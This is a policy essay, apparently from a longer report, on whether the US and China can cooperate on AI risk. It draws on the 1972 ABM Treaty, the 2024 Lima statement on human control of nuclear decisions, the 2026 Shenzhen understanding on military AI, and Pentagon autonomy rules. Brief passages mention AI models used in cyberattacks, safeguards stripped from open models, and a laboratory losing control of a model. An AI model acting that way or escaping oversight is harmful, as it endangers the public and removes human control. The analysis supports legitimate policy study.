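A cyberattack on French supermarkets in October led to a US–China dispute over AI. Hackers got into the remote controls of refrigeration systems, switched on defrosting and set the temperature to 50°C, destroying large quantities of food. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. On November 12, two days after his speech about shared risks, Bessent told the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, "That was a Chinese model", and called Chinese models "dangerous because they don't have guardrails". *US uses French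 supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) quotes a Chinese professor who saw the accusation as a pretext for suppressing China's AI industry. Bessent offered no public technical evidence, and nobody had independently confirmed the claim, according to *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI, Claims It Facilitated Cyberattacks* (International Business Times, 2026).

China's Ministry of State Security had already written about the attack on October 28. The ministry treated it as a warning about poorly protected connected machinery, in this case refrigerators, and advised people to use strong passwords and keep industrial controls off the open internet. Washington saw the problem as a dangerous Chinese product. A shared alert system will not help much if the two countries disagree this much about what has happened.

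Bessent's accusation also makes misuse, the danger the two countries most obviously share, a reason to compete. If Chinese models are dangerous because they lack guardrails, and China getting ahead is the biggest risk, then the natural defence is for the United States to stay in front and for the world to use American models. The same policy then serves both safety and rivalry, and Beijing has no reason to see it as cooperation.

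The charge has some basis. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and the National Cyber Security Centre found that attackers were using cheap open models. It also found them using illicitly resold access to models, so open release is only part of the problem. Open models can also help defenders. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using them to defend it. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

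### Talks that continued despite the chip rule

The best reply to the sceptics is that the talks continued while the rivalry over AI got worse. The American rule on chips in overseas data centres took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the latest restrictions, sat beside Trump at the meeting. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi also kept AI safety on the agenda.

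China has often let other disputes interrupt talks on shared risks. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it had suspended climate talks two years earlier. Looser chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September, so China could easily have held up the AI dialogue over them, but it agreed to the incident channel without getting them.

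This is some evidence that AI risk can be separated from the competition, but it is not strong evidence that Beijing fears AI. Beijing has other reasons to keep Trump friendly. The trade truce between the two countries expires on January 10, 2027, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted by China Money Network, calls Trump "Xi's best option" for preventing more export controls. Those concerns would have led Beijing to receive Trump warmly whatever it thought about AI. China's commerce ministry has also threatened countermeasures over the chip rule, which could yet include pulling back from the AI talks.

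Washington and Beijing seem to agree that AI can cause serious harm and that they should be able to warn each other about it. They agree more about misuse by outsiders than about loss of control, which Chinese officials discuss more readily than Trump does. But neither government has yet accepted a disadvantage to address the shared danger. A first real alert from a government whose own laboratory had lost control of a model would be much better evidence that they treat AI risk as a common threat than another summit statement.

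## Why did the superpowers limit missile defence in 1972?

Rivals have rarely agreed to give up an important weapon because of the danger it posed to both. The best-known apparent exception is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend most of their territory against each other's nuclear missiles. Both were building interceptors, missiles that destroy incoming warheads in flight, and both treated them as a main part of the arms race. If fear of war led to the treaty, the treaty is good evidence that AI risk can be separated from US–China competition. If the two countries had little to lose, or each hoped to gain on the other, the lesson for AI is different.

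### What the treaty limited

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each country to defend only two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with up to 100 interceptors in each. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one area each. The Soviets kept their system around Moscow and the Americans theirs near Grand Forks, North Dakota, according to NTI.

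Counting interceptors was not enough, because a country could lay the groundwork for a nationwide defence and add the interceptors later. The treaty therefore had further limits:

- **Radars.** A missile defence needs very large radars, which take years to build. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be of little use for defending the interior.
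- **Other types of system.** Neither country could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.
- **Upgrades.** Launchers could not fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, and neither country could give its anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop ballistic missiles.

Each country monitored the other with satellites and other "national technical means", without inspectors visiting, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. A Standing Consultative Commission of officials from both countries dealt with complaints and unclear cases. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests".

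### Why a shield can be dangerous

A missile defence too weak to stop a full attack may still stop a smaller one. Suppose each country has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 percent of the other side's missiles before they could launch. The victim could then retaliate with only 100. Strategists called such a retaliation "ragged", as *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) explains. The table shows how many warheads would hit a country with and without 100 interceptors that never miss.

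| | No interceptors | 100 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits, and the rival attacks with everything** | 1,000 | 900 |
| **It strikes first, and the rival retaliates** | 100 | 0 |

A country without interceptors that struck first would still suffer 100 nuclear explosions, which should deter almost anyone. Interceptors would prevent all 100, but the country could still be destroyed if it waited and the other side struck first. If both countries had interceptors, each would have a reason to attack first in a crisis and would know that the other did too.

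The problem remains even though real interceptors sometimes miss. If half of them failed, they would still stop half of the retaliation, but only 5 percent of a full attack. Submarines weaken the example more, because an attacker cannot easily find them, and both countries had hundreds of missiles at sea by 1972.

Defences also encourage arms races. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* distinguishes this danger from the danger in a crisis. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles, an attack would destroy 90 percent of them, and the attacker has 100 interceptors that each stop one warhead. To still land 100 warheads in retaliation, the country would need 200 surviving missiles. It would therefore have to start with 2,000, which means building ten new missiles for every interceptor. Putting several warheads on each missile was cheaper. With three on each, the 100 missiles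 that survived from the original 1,000 would carry 300 warheads, and 200 would get through.

Some officials in Washington liked the idea of weaker Soviet retaliation. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviets retaliate after an American first strike. Kissinger thought that a president who faced stronger retaliation might be less resolute in a crisis, as Burr (2001) explains in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. People could therefore agree that defences would weaken retaliation and still disagree about whether to limit them.

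The treaty also fits Robert Powell's model of relative gains, in which rivals can tolerate unequal gains while war remains too destructive to be a real option. Nationwide defences might have led a superpower to expect less damage from a nuclear war if it struck first. By limiting these defences, the superpowers helped keep war too destructive to consider, which made other bargains between them less risky.

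### From Glassboro to Moscow

Soviet leaders at first rejected limits on missile defence. In February 1967 British ministers raised the idea with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in London. Kosygin had heard the American argument that offensive missiles cost less than defences against them, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". But he accepted that defences were expensive and led the other side to build more missiles, according to the US State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). He preferred to abolish nuclear weapons.

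That June, Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson asked repeatedly when and where his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could begin talks. Over lunch, McNamara explained to Kosygin why defences were destabilising. A photo caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to Read's summary in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the main cause of tension and that any talks had to include them. Johnson said he meant both kinds of weapon. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Kosygin then said he saw little prospect of disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

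The Soviet government also seems to have suspected a trick. In August an American diplomat in Moscow assured the Soviet ambassador to Washington that the United States was not trying to "freeze an advantage", according to a letter published by the National Security Archive (1967). Chinese commentators have similar suspicions about American AI safety proposals.

The Soviet government agreed to talks in 1968, too late for Johnson to hold them before he left office. In March 1969 the Nixon administration proposed Safeguard, a system of 12 sites that would protect American missiles and guard cities against an accidental launch or a small Chinese attack. According to the National Security Archive, influential scientists doubted that such a complex system would work, and many senators agreed.

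On August 6, 1969, Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote. Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, first proposed ending all work on it, including research, and lost 89 to 11. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* recounts that other opponents then persuaded her to try again with a version that allowed research on different systems. The senators split 50–50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against the amendment. A milder amendment, which would have blocked only deployment, failed 51 to 49 the same day, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*.

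The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki that November. In April 1970 the Americans offered, among other options, to let each country defend only its capital. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get money for Safeguard from Congress. The Soviets showed interest instead. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that a leak would hurt Safeguard's chances in Congress.

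The talks then stalled over offensive weapons until May 1971, when the two governments agreed to combine a treaty on defences with "certain measures" on missiles. The Pentagon meanwhile asked for four American defence sites to one Soviet site. American negotiators later reduced this to two to one, but the Soviets insisted on equal numbers and got them. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. According to the US Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*, the two opponents called it "immoral" to give up a means of protecting Americans. Kosygin had objected to limits on missile defence on much the same grounds five years earlier.

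### Did scientists change Soviet minds?

In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Evangelista credits networks of scientists with much of this change. From 1957, the Pugwash Conferences brought together American, Soviet and other scientists to discuss nuclear weapons. According to Evangelista, the Americans convinced their Soviet colleagues that missile defences were destabilising, and the Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders.

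There is good evidence that the Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* quotes a letter in which a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences recalled that American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s.

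It is much harder to show that the scientists then persuaded the leaders. Some scientists had access to Brezhnev and Kosygin, but there is almost no record of what they said. Kosygin's remarks in London show that by early 1967 he understood how defences could drive an arms race but still argued for them. He could have learned the argument from scientists, American officials or the press. Soviet diplomats were also thinking about the problem. In a memoir, Timerbaev (2023) describes a senior colleague at the foreign ministry who thought a nationwide defence was virtually impossible to build and that trying would only provoke the other side.

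Rani thinks Soviet leaders were about as likely to have needed the scientists' argument as to have already given up on the technology. That seems fair. The scientists probably made a limit easier for Soviet officials to accept, but the officials might have accepted one without them.

### A weapon that barely worked

The Soviets had reasons to be disappointed with their missile defence. They had planned 128 interceptors around Moscow but had built only 64 by 1969–70, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002). In August 1970 CIA analysts thought the Soviets had cut back probably because they realised that a determined attack would overwhelm or exhaust the system. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Even the upgraded Soviet system, in service from 1979, could stop only "a single ballistic missile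 from some directions", or up to six shorter-range missiles from West Germany, according to an internal Soviet document translated in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Very modest expectations* (2012).

The American system, Safeguard, did no better. Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the sites protecting missiles. Safeguard's only site became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

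The poor performance of missile defence makes the treaty a weaker precedent for AI, because it is easier to give up something that does not work. But poor performance cannot fully explain the treaty. If both governments had thought missile defence would always be useless, neither would have needed a treaty to stop the other from building it. They also banned defences in space, which nobody could yet build, so they were probably more worried about what the technology might become.

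### Congress forces Nixon's hand

In the United States, the cost and the technical doubts mattered mainly because they turned Congress against Safeguard. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that domestic politics most directly shaped Nixon's approach to arms control. Nixon wanted Safeguard partly to bargain for an end to the Soviet missile build-up. But anger over Vietnam was growing into a wider revolt against military programmes, and the narrow Senate vote showed that new ones would be hard to fund. By late 1970 the war continued, an overture to China had stalled, and Nixon needed a diplomatic success. He publicly praised the agreements for making both countries safer, but privately shared many of his critics' doubts.

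This explanation fits the timing of the American proposals well, since these became more modest as support in Congress fell. It accounts for much less of Moscow's decision, because no Soviet legislature could refuse the money. According to the historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Cameron cites, Soviet leaders wanted to turn their growing military power into diplomatic influence and prestige. They also worried about Safeguard, and a treaty could restrain the Americans while requiring the Soviets to give up little.

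### Restraint as a way to compete

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) argues that the Pentagon's leaders supported the treaty for competitive reasons. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American strength in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce far better defences than the Soviets could build. But by the autumn of 1969 they doubted that Congress would soon pay for more than two sites, so they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same number.

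Suppose that, without a treaty, Congress would have paid for two sites and the Soviet Union would have built ten. A limit of two sites each would then favour the United States, because the Soviet Union would give up eight sites and the United States none. Joseph Grieco's critics similarly said that a state should compare a deal with what would happen without it.

Laird and Packard also protected the chance to compete later. They insisted on keeping a working American site to gain experience, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify. The treaty allowed research that stopped short of testing. Officials in the Pentagon and on Kissinger's staff who favoured competition insisted on the withdrawal clause, despite the Soviet delegates' objections.

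The agreement on offensive missiles, which Nixon signed at the same summit, followed the same pattern. It froze the United States at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union at 1,618. But it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and American engineers were ahead in building missiles whose warheads could each hit a separate target. The administration expected to have about 3,200 of these warheads when the agreement expired in 1977. Cameron summarises Maurer as arguing that Washington had steered the arms race towards technology, where the United States was strongest.

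The Pentagon's behaviour also shows the limits of this explanation. In August 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against cutting money for more Safeguard sites. Once it seemed that Congress might pay for a bigger system, Laird and Packard regretted the low limit and tried to change it, asking for four American sites to one Soviet site. They evidently supported an equal limit only when they could not have an American lead in missile defence. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who led the arms control agency, also wanted a treaty, and they thought missile defences were dangerous whoever built them.

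Of the four explanations, I find the combination of Congress and competition the most convincing for the American side. For the Soviet side, the most likely explanation is that its own technology was poor and it feared better American technology, with the scientists playing a smaller part. The two governments could sign for different reasons. Each could believe that an unlimited race would hurt it more than the treaty would, even if they disagreed about who would eventually win.

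This is a problem for the concession argument, which assumes that a state gives something away when it accepts restraint. Laird and Packard accepted a limit because they thought it would hold their rival back more. An American president who expected voters or Congress to slow AI development at home might likewise want a treaty that slowed China. But a government that proposes a limit to gain an advantage also gives its rival a reason to refuse, and both countries will sign only if their expectations differ in a way that makes the treaty attractive to each.

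Leaving multiple warheads unrestricted also increased the danger the treaty was supposed to reduce. A missile with three warheads can attack three silos, so these weapons made a first strike more tempting. The Soviets soon built their own multiple-warhead missiles, and by the late 1980s each side had roughly 10,000 or more long-range warheads. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued about numbers while neglecting technology. A treaty that capped the size of AI training runs but ignored new training methods could fail in the same way.

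### What does not carry over to AI

The treaty was partly a result of better relations between the superpowers and partly a cause of them. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it during détente, when tension over Berlin was also easing. But the talks began in 1969, when American troops were fighting an ally of Moscow, and Brezhnev received Nixon at the 1972 summit even though, two weeks earlier, Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were unloading. The treaty therefore does not support the claim that cooperation has to wait until a rivalry eases.

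The technical differences between missile defence and AI matter more. A radar for missile defence can be as big as a large building and takes years to construct, so satellites could spot one long before it worked. A data centre is also easy to see, but it is hard to tell what it is used for. Interceptors have no civilian use, so limiting them did not make either economy less productive, whereas a limit on AI models could affect banks, hospitals and laboratories. A narrow military limit, such as the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons, is much closer to the 1972 agreement.

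The biggest difference may be that AI works much better than missile defence did. Congress resented paying for Safeguard, but AI companies expect to make money from their models, and their investors and customers would resist a limit. A president looking for a reason to limit AI would have less support than Nixon had.

### Krasnoyarsk and after

The hardest test of the treaty's monitoring came in 1983, when American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory rather than outward. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration called it a violation, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted it was. The Soviet Union agreed to take the radar down.

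Critics of arms control such as Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, argue that Moscow routinely evaded or broke its agreements. The Krasnoyarsk radar supports part of that charge, since the Soviets broke a clear rule by building it and denied this for six years. However, it was probably an early-warning radar built in a convenient place, not the beginning of a nationwide defence. The Americans also found it before it worked, so it had not yet given the Soviets any advantage. A secret AI training run could be over in months, which would leave much less time to argue about it.

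The United States tested the treaty's limits too. In 1983 Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences that included weapons in space, and his administration's lawyers later reinterpreted the treaty to allow more testing. Bill Clinton's administration returned to the original reading. But by the late 1990s many American conservatives thought the technology was ready and worried about missiles from countries such as North Korea. Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty, and Russia refused. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty on June 13, 2002. It began building a missile defence site in Alaska days later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

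Maurer sees the withdrawal as a natural end for a treaty that some of its American supporters had always considered temporary. It had restrained the Soviets while the United States was not ready to build missile defences. The treaty lasted thirty years, which is a long time for an agreement between rivals, but it survived only while those who wanted stability and those who wanted an advantage could both support it. AI changes much faster than missile defence did, so a similar bargain might end much sooner.

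By 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, meant mainly to stop a small long-range missile attack by North Korea. The 1972 treaty had allowed 100 at a single site. In January 2025 Trump ordered a shield for the whole country against missiles from any enemy, including "peer" powers, with interceptors in space. He later named it Golden Dome and put its cost at $175 billion. The treaty would have banned both the nationwide shield and the interceptors in space. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly called the plan "deeply destabilizing", which is close to what McNamara had told Kosygin at Glassboro.

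## What have the two governments agreed about human control of weapons?

The United States and China have no treaty on military AI. They agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024 and reached a spoken understanding about military operations in 2026. Both limit how the two countries use AI but not what they build, and both concern armed force, where rivals have the most reason to distrust each other.

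### The words from Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. They issued no joint document, and each government published its own account. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...". The Chinese text from Xinhua reads 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which means roughly that the decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control.

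The two versions match on the main point, since both cover only the decision to use the weapons. The term "AI" doesn't appear in the clause in either version, although the clause follows remarks about AI. Read literally, the promise would also rule out an ordinary computer program that launched missiles by fixed rules. A short Xinhua news item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), describes human control "instead of AI", a narrower wording that appears in neither formal readout.

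The two governments' accounts differ more in the surrounding text. In the American readout, both leaders also stress developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". Xinhua's Chinese text has no such sentence, and neither does the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English version, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A ministry spokesperson later included one in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Anyone who read only the main Chinese account would not know that the leaders discussed other military uses of AI, though the omission doesn't change the nuclear commitment.

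### The one step it covers

Retaliating against a nuclear attack takes several steps. In the United States they work roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | Does the Lima statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars track the missiles | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | No |
| Advice | Commanders brief the president on the options | No |
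| **Decision** | **The president orders a strike or decides against one** | **Yes** |
| Transmission | Staff send coded orders to crews, who check the codes and launch | No |

A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes less, so a president might have only minutes to decide. China's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, controls its nuclear weapons. China's declared policy is never to use them first, but the Pentagon believes China is preparing to retaliate before incoming missiles land. That would make the warning and assessment steps more important there too.

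The Lima statement would allow AI to sort satellite data, judge whether an alarm is real and draft the president's options. American commanders want some of this help. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions. Sun (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is "unrealistic" and that both sides should consider AI's possible benefits there.

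Some summaries overstate what the two leaders agreed. In the Brookings collection on AI and US–China relations, for example, Patricia Kim incorrectly writes that the two countries pledged to "exclude AI from nuclear command and control systems".

The difference matters because a human decision depends on the information behind it. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. A country could give Petrov's job of warning and assessment to an AI without breaking the Lima promise, as long as a person made the final decision.

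### More than a year of negotiation

When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed to hold government talks on AI but reached no agreement about nuclear weapons. Officials met in Geneva the following May. Jake Sullivan writes in his Asialink article that the meeting produced no significant results, although the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

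According to Sullivan, the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so a deal with Washington would move Beijing's position somewhat away from Moscow's. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions that China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. China had suspended such talks just four months before it accepted the sentence.

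R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser who wrote another essay in the Brookings collection, says unofficial talks also helped. He credits a "halting dialogue" that people outside government kept going under presidents of both parties, when there was no formal contact. Edelman took a close interest in such talks and may overrate them, but his account suggests that experts had more influence on this agreement than on the later talks between Trump and Xi.

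Sullivan was modest about the agreement that day. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and that "you need to start somewhere". He replied "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

### Wider texts in Seoul and New York

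In September 2024, two months before Lima, a summit on military AI in Seoul produced a declaration with a broader nuclear clause. It called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, which covers warning, advice and transmission as well as the decision itself. The United States endorsed the declaration and China did not. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had since changed its position, he declined to speak for the Chinese. The Lima sentence was probably easier to accept because it was narrower, but China may have objected to what the Seoul declaration said about the many other military uses of AI it covered.

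In late 2025, the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority to adopt a resolution calling on nuclear-armed states to keep human control over command systems that include AI and to publish policies to that effect. The United States voted against it, and China appears to have abstained.

The votes don't mean that either government wants machines to launch missiles. Nuclear-armed states often resist resolutions in which other countries tell them how to run their arsenals, and this one dealt with the whole command system. Still, neither government voted for the resolution, which is related to the Lima principle, and that makes one of Sun's proposals look difficult. Sun wants Washington and Beijing to bring Britain, France and Russia into the principle and to promote it together at the UN.

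### What Bessent announced in 2026

The Trump administration's own version came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who gave an interview to CNBC on November 20, 2026, the day after the Shenzhen summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
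- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are different rules. If a general approved an air campaign and an AI then picked every target without asking anyone, that would satisfy the third rule, because a human launched the operation, but break the first. Whether it would break the second depends on whether each strike counts as a major action. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, because a person who only watches a screen is arguably involved.

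Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the race for AI supremacy would not affect it. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In effect, he was claiming that the two governments can separate this one danger from their rivalry while they continue to compete.

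The Chinese account of the meeting, published by Xinhua, is much more general. In it, Xi repeats his call to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. Xinhua presents the remark as his own request, not as something the two presidents agreed on.

Trump and Xi did issue a joint text in Shenzhen, at a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. Xinhua published it as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI. Russia's earlier opposition to such language may be one reason, though the three may not have discussed it. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented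 summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no date for the dialogue, and that Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

As of November 28, neither Washington nor Beijing had explained how the understanding on military AI would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). No written version seems to have appeared since. Bessent sat beside Trump at the meeting, so the presidents very probably did discuss the subject, but it is much less clear whether Xi accepted a rule or just agreed with a sentiment. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami and could put something in writing there.

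### Did the promises cost anything?

The Lima statement is, in one respect, good evidence that AI risk can be separated from US–China competition. China had long avoided serious discussion of its nuclear posture with the United States, and at the Lima meeting Xi complained about American export controls on chips while Biden defended them. The two governments still agreed to the statement, and Beijing is not known to have received anything in return.

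But this was an easy promise to make, because neither government had wanted to give up human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions, which is broader than what Biden agreed with Xi. The administration added a formal prohibition in October 2024. Presidents and party leaders also have a personal reason to keep this power. Xi has spent years tightening the party's command of the armed forces and is unlikely to let software decide whether to launch a nuclear strike. In Grieco's formula, both sides' military gains from the deal were close to zero, so even a government that cared a lot about relative power had no reason to refuse.

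Automated launch has had supporters, though. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for ordering retaliation if a first strike had killed the country's leaders. In 2019 two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needed an automated system because new weapons were leaving a president less time to respond. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a military reason to want such a system. China probably has a stronger reason than the United States, because its arsenal of more than 600 warheads is much smaller than the American one.

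The Lima statement ruled out an option with some military value, though probably not one that tempted either president. The main concessions were political, because Beijing had to separate itself from Moscow and relax an old habit of avoiding nuclear talks. The statement was a real but small act of restraint. It provides little evidence about whether the two governments would accept limits that made either country's AI less capable, and McGuire's view that nuclear command is a special case is hard to dismiss.

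The 2026 understanding would require both countries to give up far more if it meant what the first of Bessent's three versions implies. Both armed forces want AI to speed up command and to direct large numbers of drones, and people could not review every decision such a force makes in combat. A strict rule requiring human involvement would take away much of that speed. The understanding's vagueness may therefore have allowed the two presidents to agree to it.

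### What an unverified promise can still do

Nobody can verify either commitment. An inspector would have to examine each country's most secret systems, and engineers could change the software as soon as the inspector left. This is the most extreme form of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because what the inspector learned about a command system would also help an enemy disable it. Sun expects little transparency about nuclear systems in the near term.

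Unverified nuclear promises have a poor recent record. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the leaders of five nuclear powers, including Russia, also declared in January 2022 that nobody should fight a nuclear war. Fifty-two days later, Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. Russia has not used them, so it has not broken the literal promise, but its threats showed that the declaration offered little reassurance.

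A promise about automated launch could be more useful because it addresses a fear that was partly mistaken. Edelman recalls that around 2020, serious defence officials in both Washington and Beijing were nearly convinced that the other country was putting AI on or near the nuclear button. He calls this a "hallucination", since the AI of the time was brittle and hard to explain. But officials who believe a rival's missiles could launch at machine speed have a reason to speed up their own response.

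Some invented numbers show how suspicion alone can cause the outcome that both sides fear. Suppose that keeping humans in charge is worth 10 to a country if its rival does the same, and 0 if the rival has automated. Automating is worth 7 if the rival keeps humans in charge and 4 if it does not. Both countries do best when neither automates. But if q is the chance that the rival has automated, a country will keep humans in charge only if

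10(1 − q) > 7(1 − q) + 4q

which means that q has to be below 3/7, or about 43 percent. A country that puts the chance at 50 percent will automate out of fear. If a statement by the rival's president lowers its estimate to 40 percent, it will keep humans in charge, even though nothing about the rival's weapons has changed.

But the statement has to be believable. In this example, a country that was secretly automating would also prefer its rival to keep humans in charge, because it would then get 7 instead of 4, so it would make the same promise as an honest country. The economist Robert Aumann raised this objection to unenforced promises in games of this kind.

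The objection is somewhat weaker for nuclear weapons. A government that automated retaliation to deter attack would have a reason to announce the system, because it cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. This makes a denial slightly more credible. However, the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. One explanation is that the system was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to fire on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed.

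The promise may have more effect inside each government than between them. Running a nuclear force takes thousands of officers, engineers and officials. A planner who proposes automated launch now has to explain why the country should break its leader's public promise, and a colleague who objects can quote that promise. People in both countries can quote the Lima statement. For the 2026 understanding, American officers can cite an interview with the Treasury secretary, but a Chinese officer who had read only Xinhua's account of Shenzhen would not know that Xi had agreed to anything about military operations.

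## Which reliability measures do militaries want regardless of rivals?

Unreliable weapons often harm the side that uses them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery's computer misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the battery shot it down, killing its crew of two. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The US Army wanted to prevent such accidents regardless of what its enemies did.

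Armed forces on both sides have reason to want AI weapons they can control. If each side would take precautions regardless of what the other did, they could reduce some of AI's dangers without either making a concession.

### Five measures and their costs

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. It calls for realistic testing, protection against tampering, limits on where and how long a weapon operates, ways to deactivate it, and trained operators.

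Realistic testing finds mistakes that a weapon makes only outside the laboratory. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a robot that engineers had spent six days training to detect approaching marines. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it unnoticed and all succeeded. Two somersaulted towards it and two hid under a cardboard box, which worked because the robot had only learned what walking people look like. An enemy would have found such tricks too. But testing takes time, and the directive requires more testing when the software changes, so a drone maker that updates its software every few weeks could spend much of a war testing it.

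Protection against tampering makes it harder for an enemy to take over a weapon, feed it false signals or copy it. In 2011 Iran captured a largely intact American stealth drone and said its engineers had deceived the drone's navigation system, though American officials blamed a malfunction. Encryption and sealed components help, but they make a weapon more expensive and harder to repair near the front.

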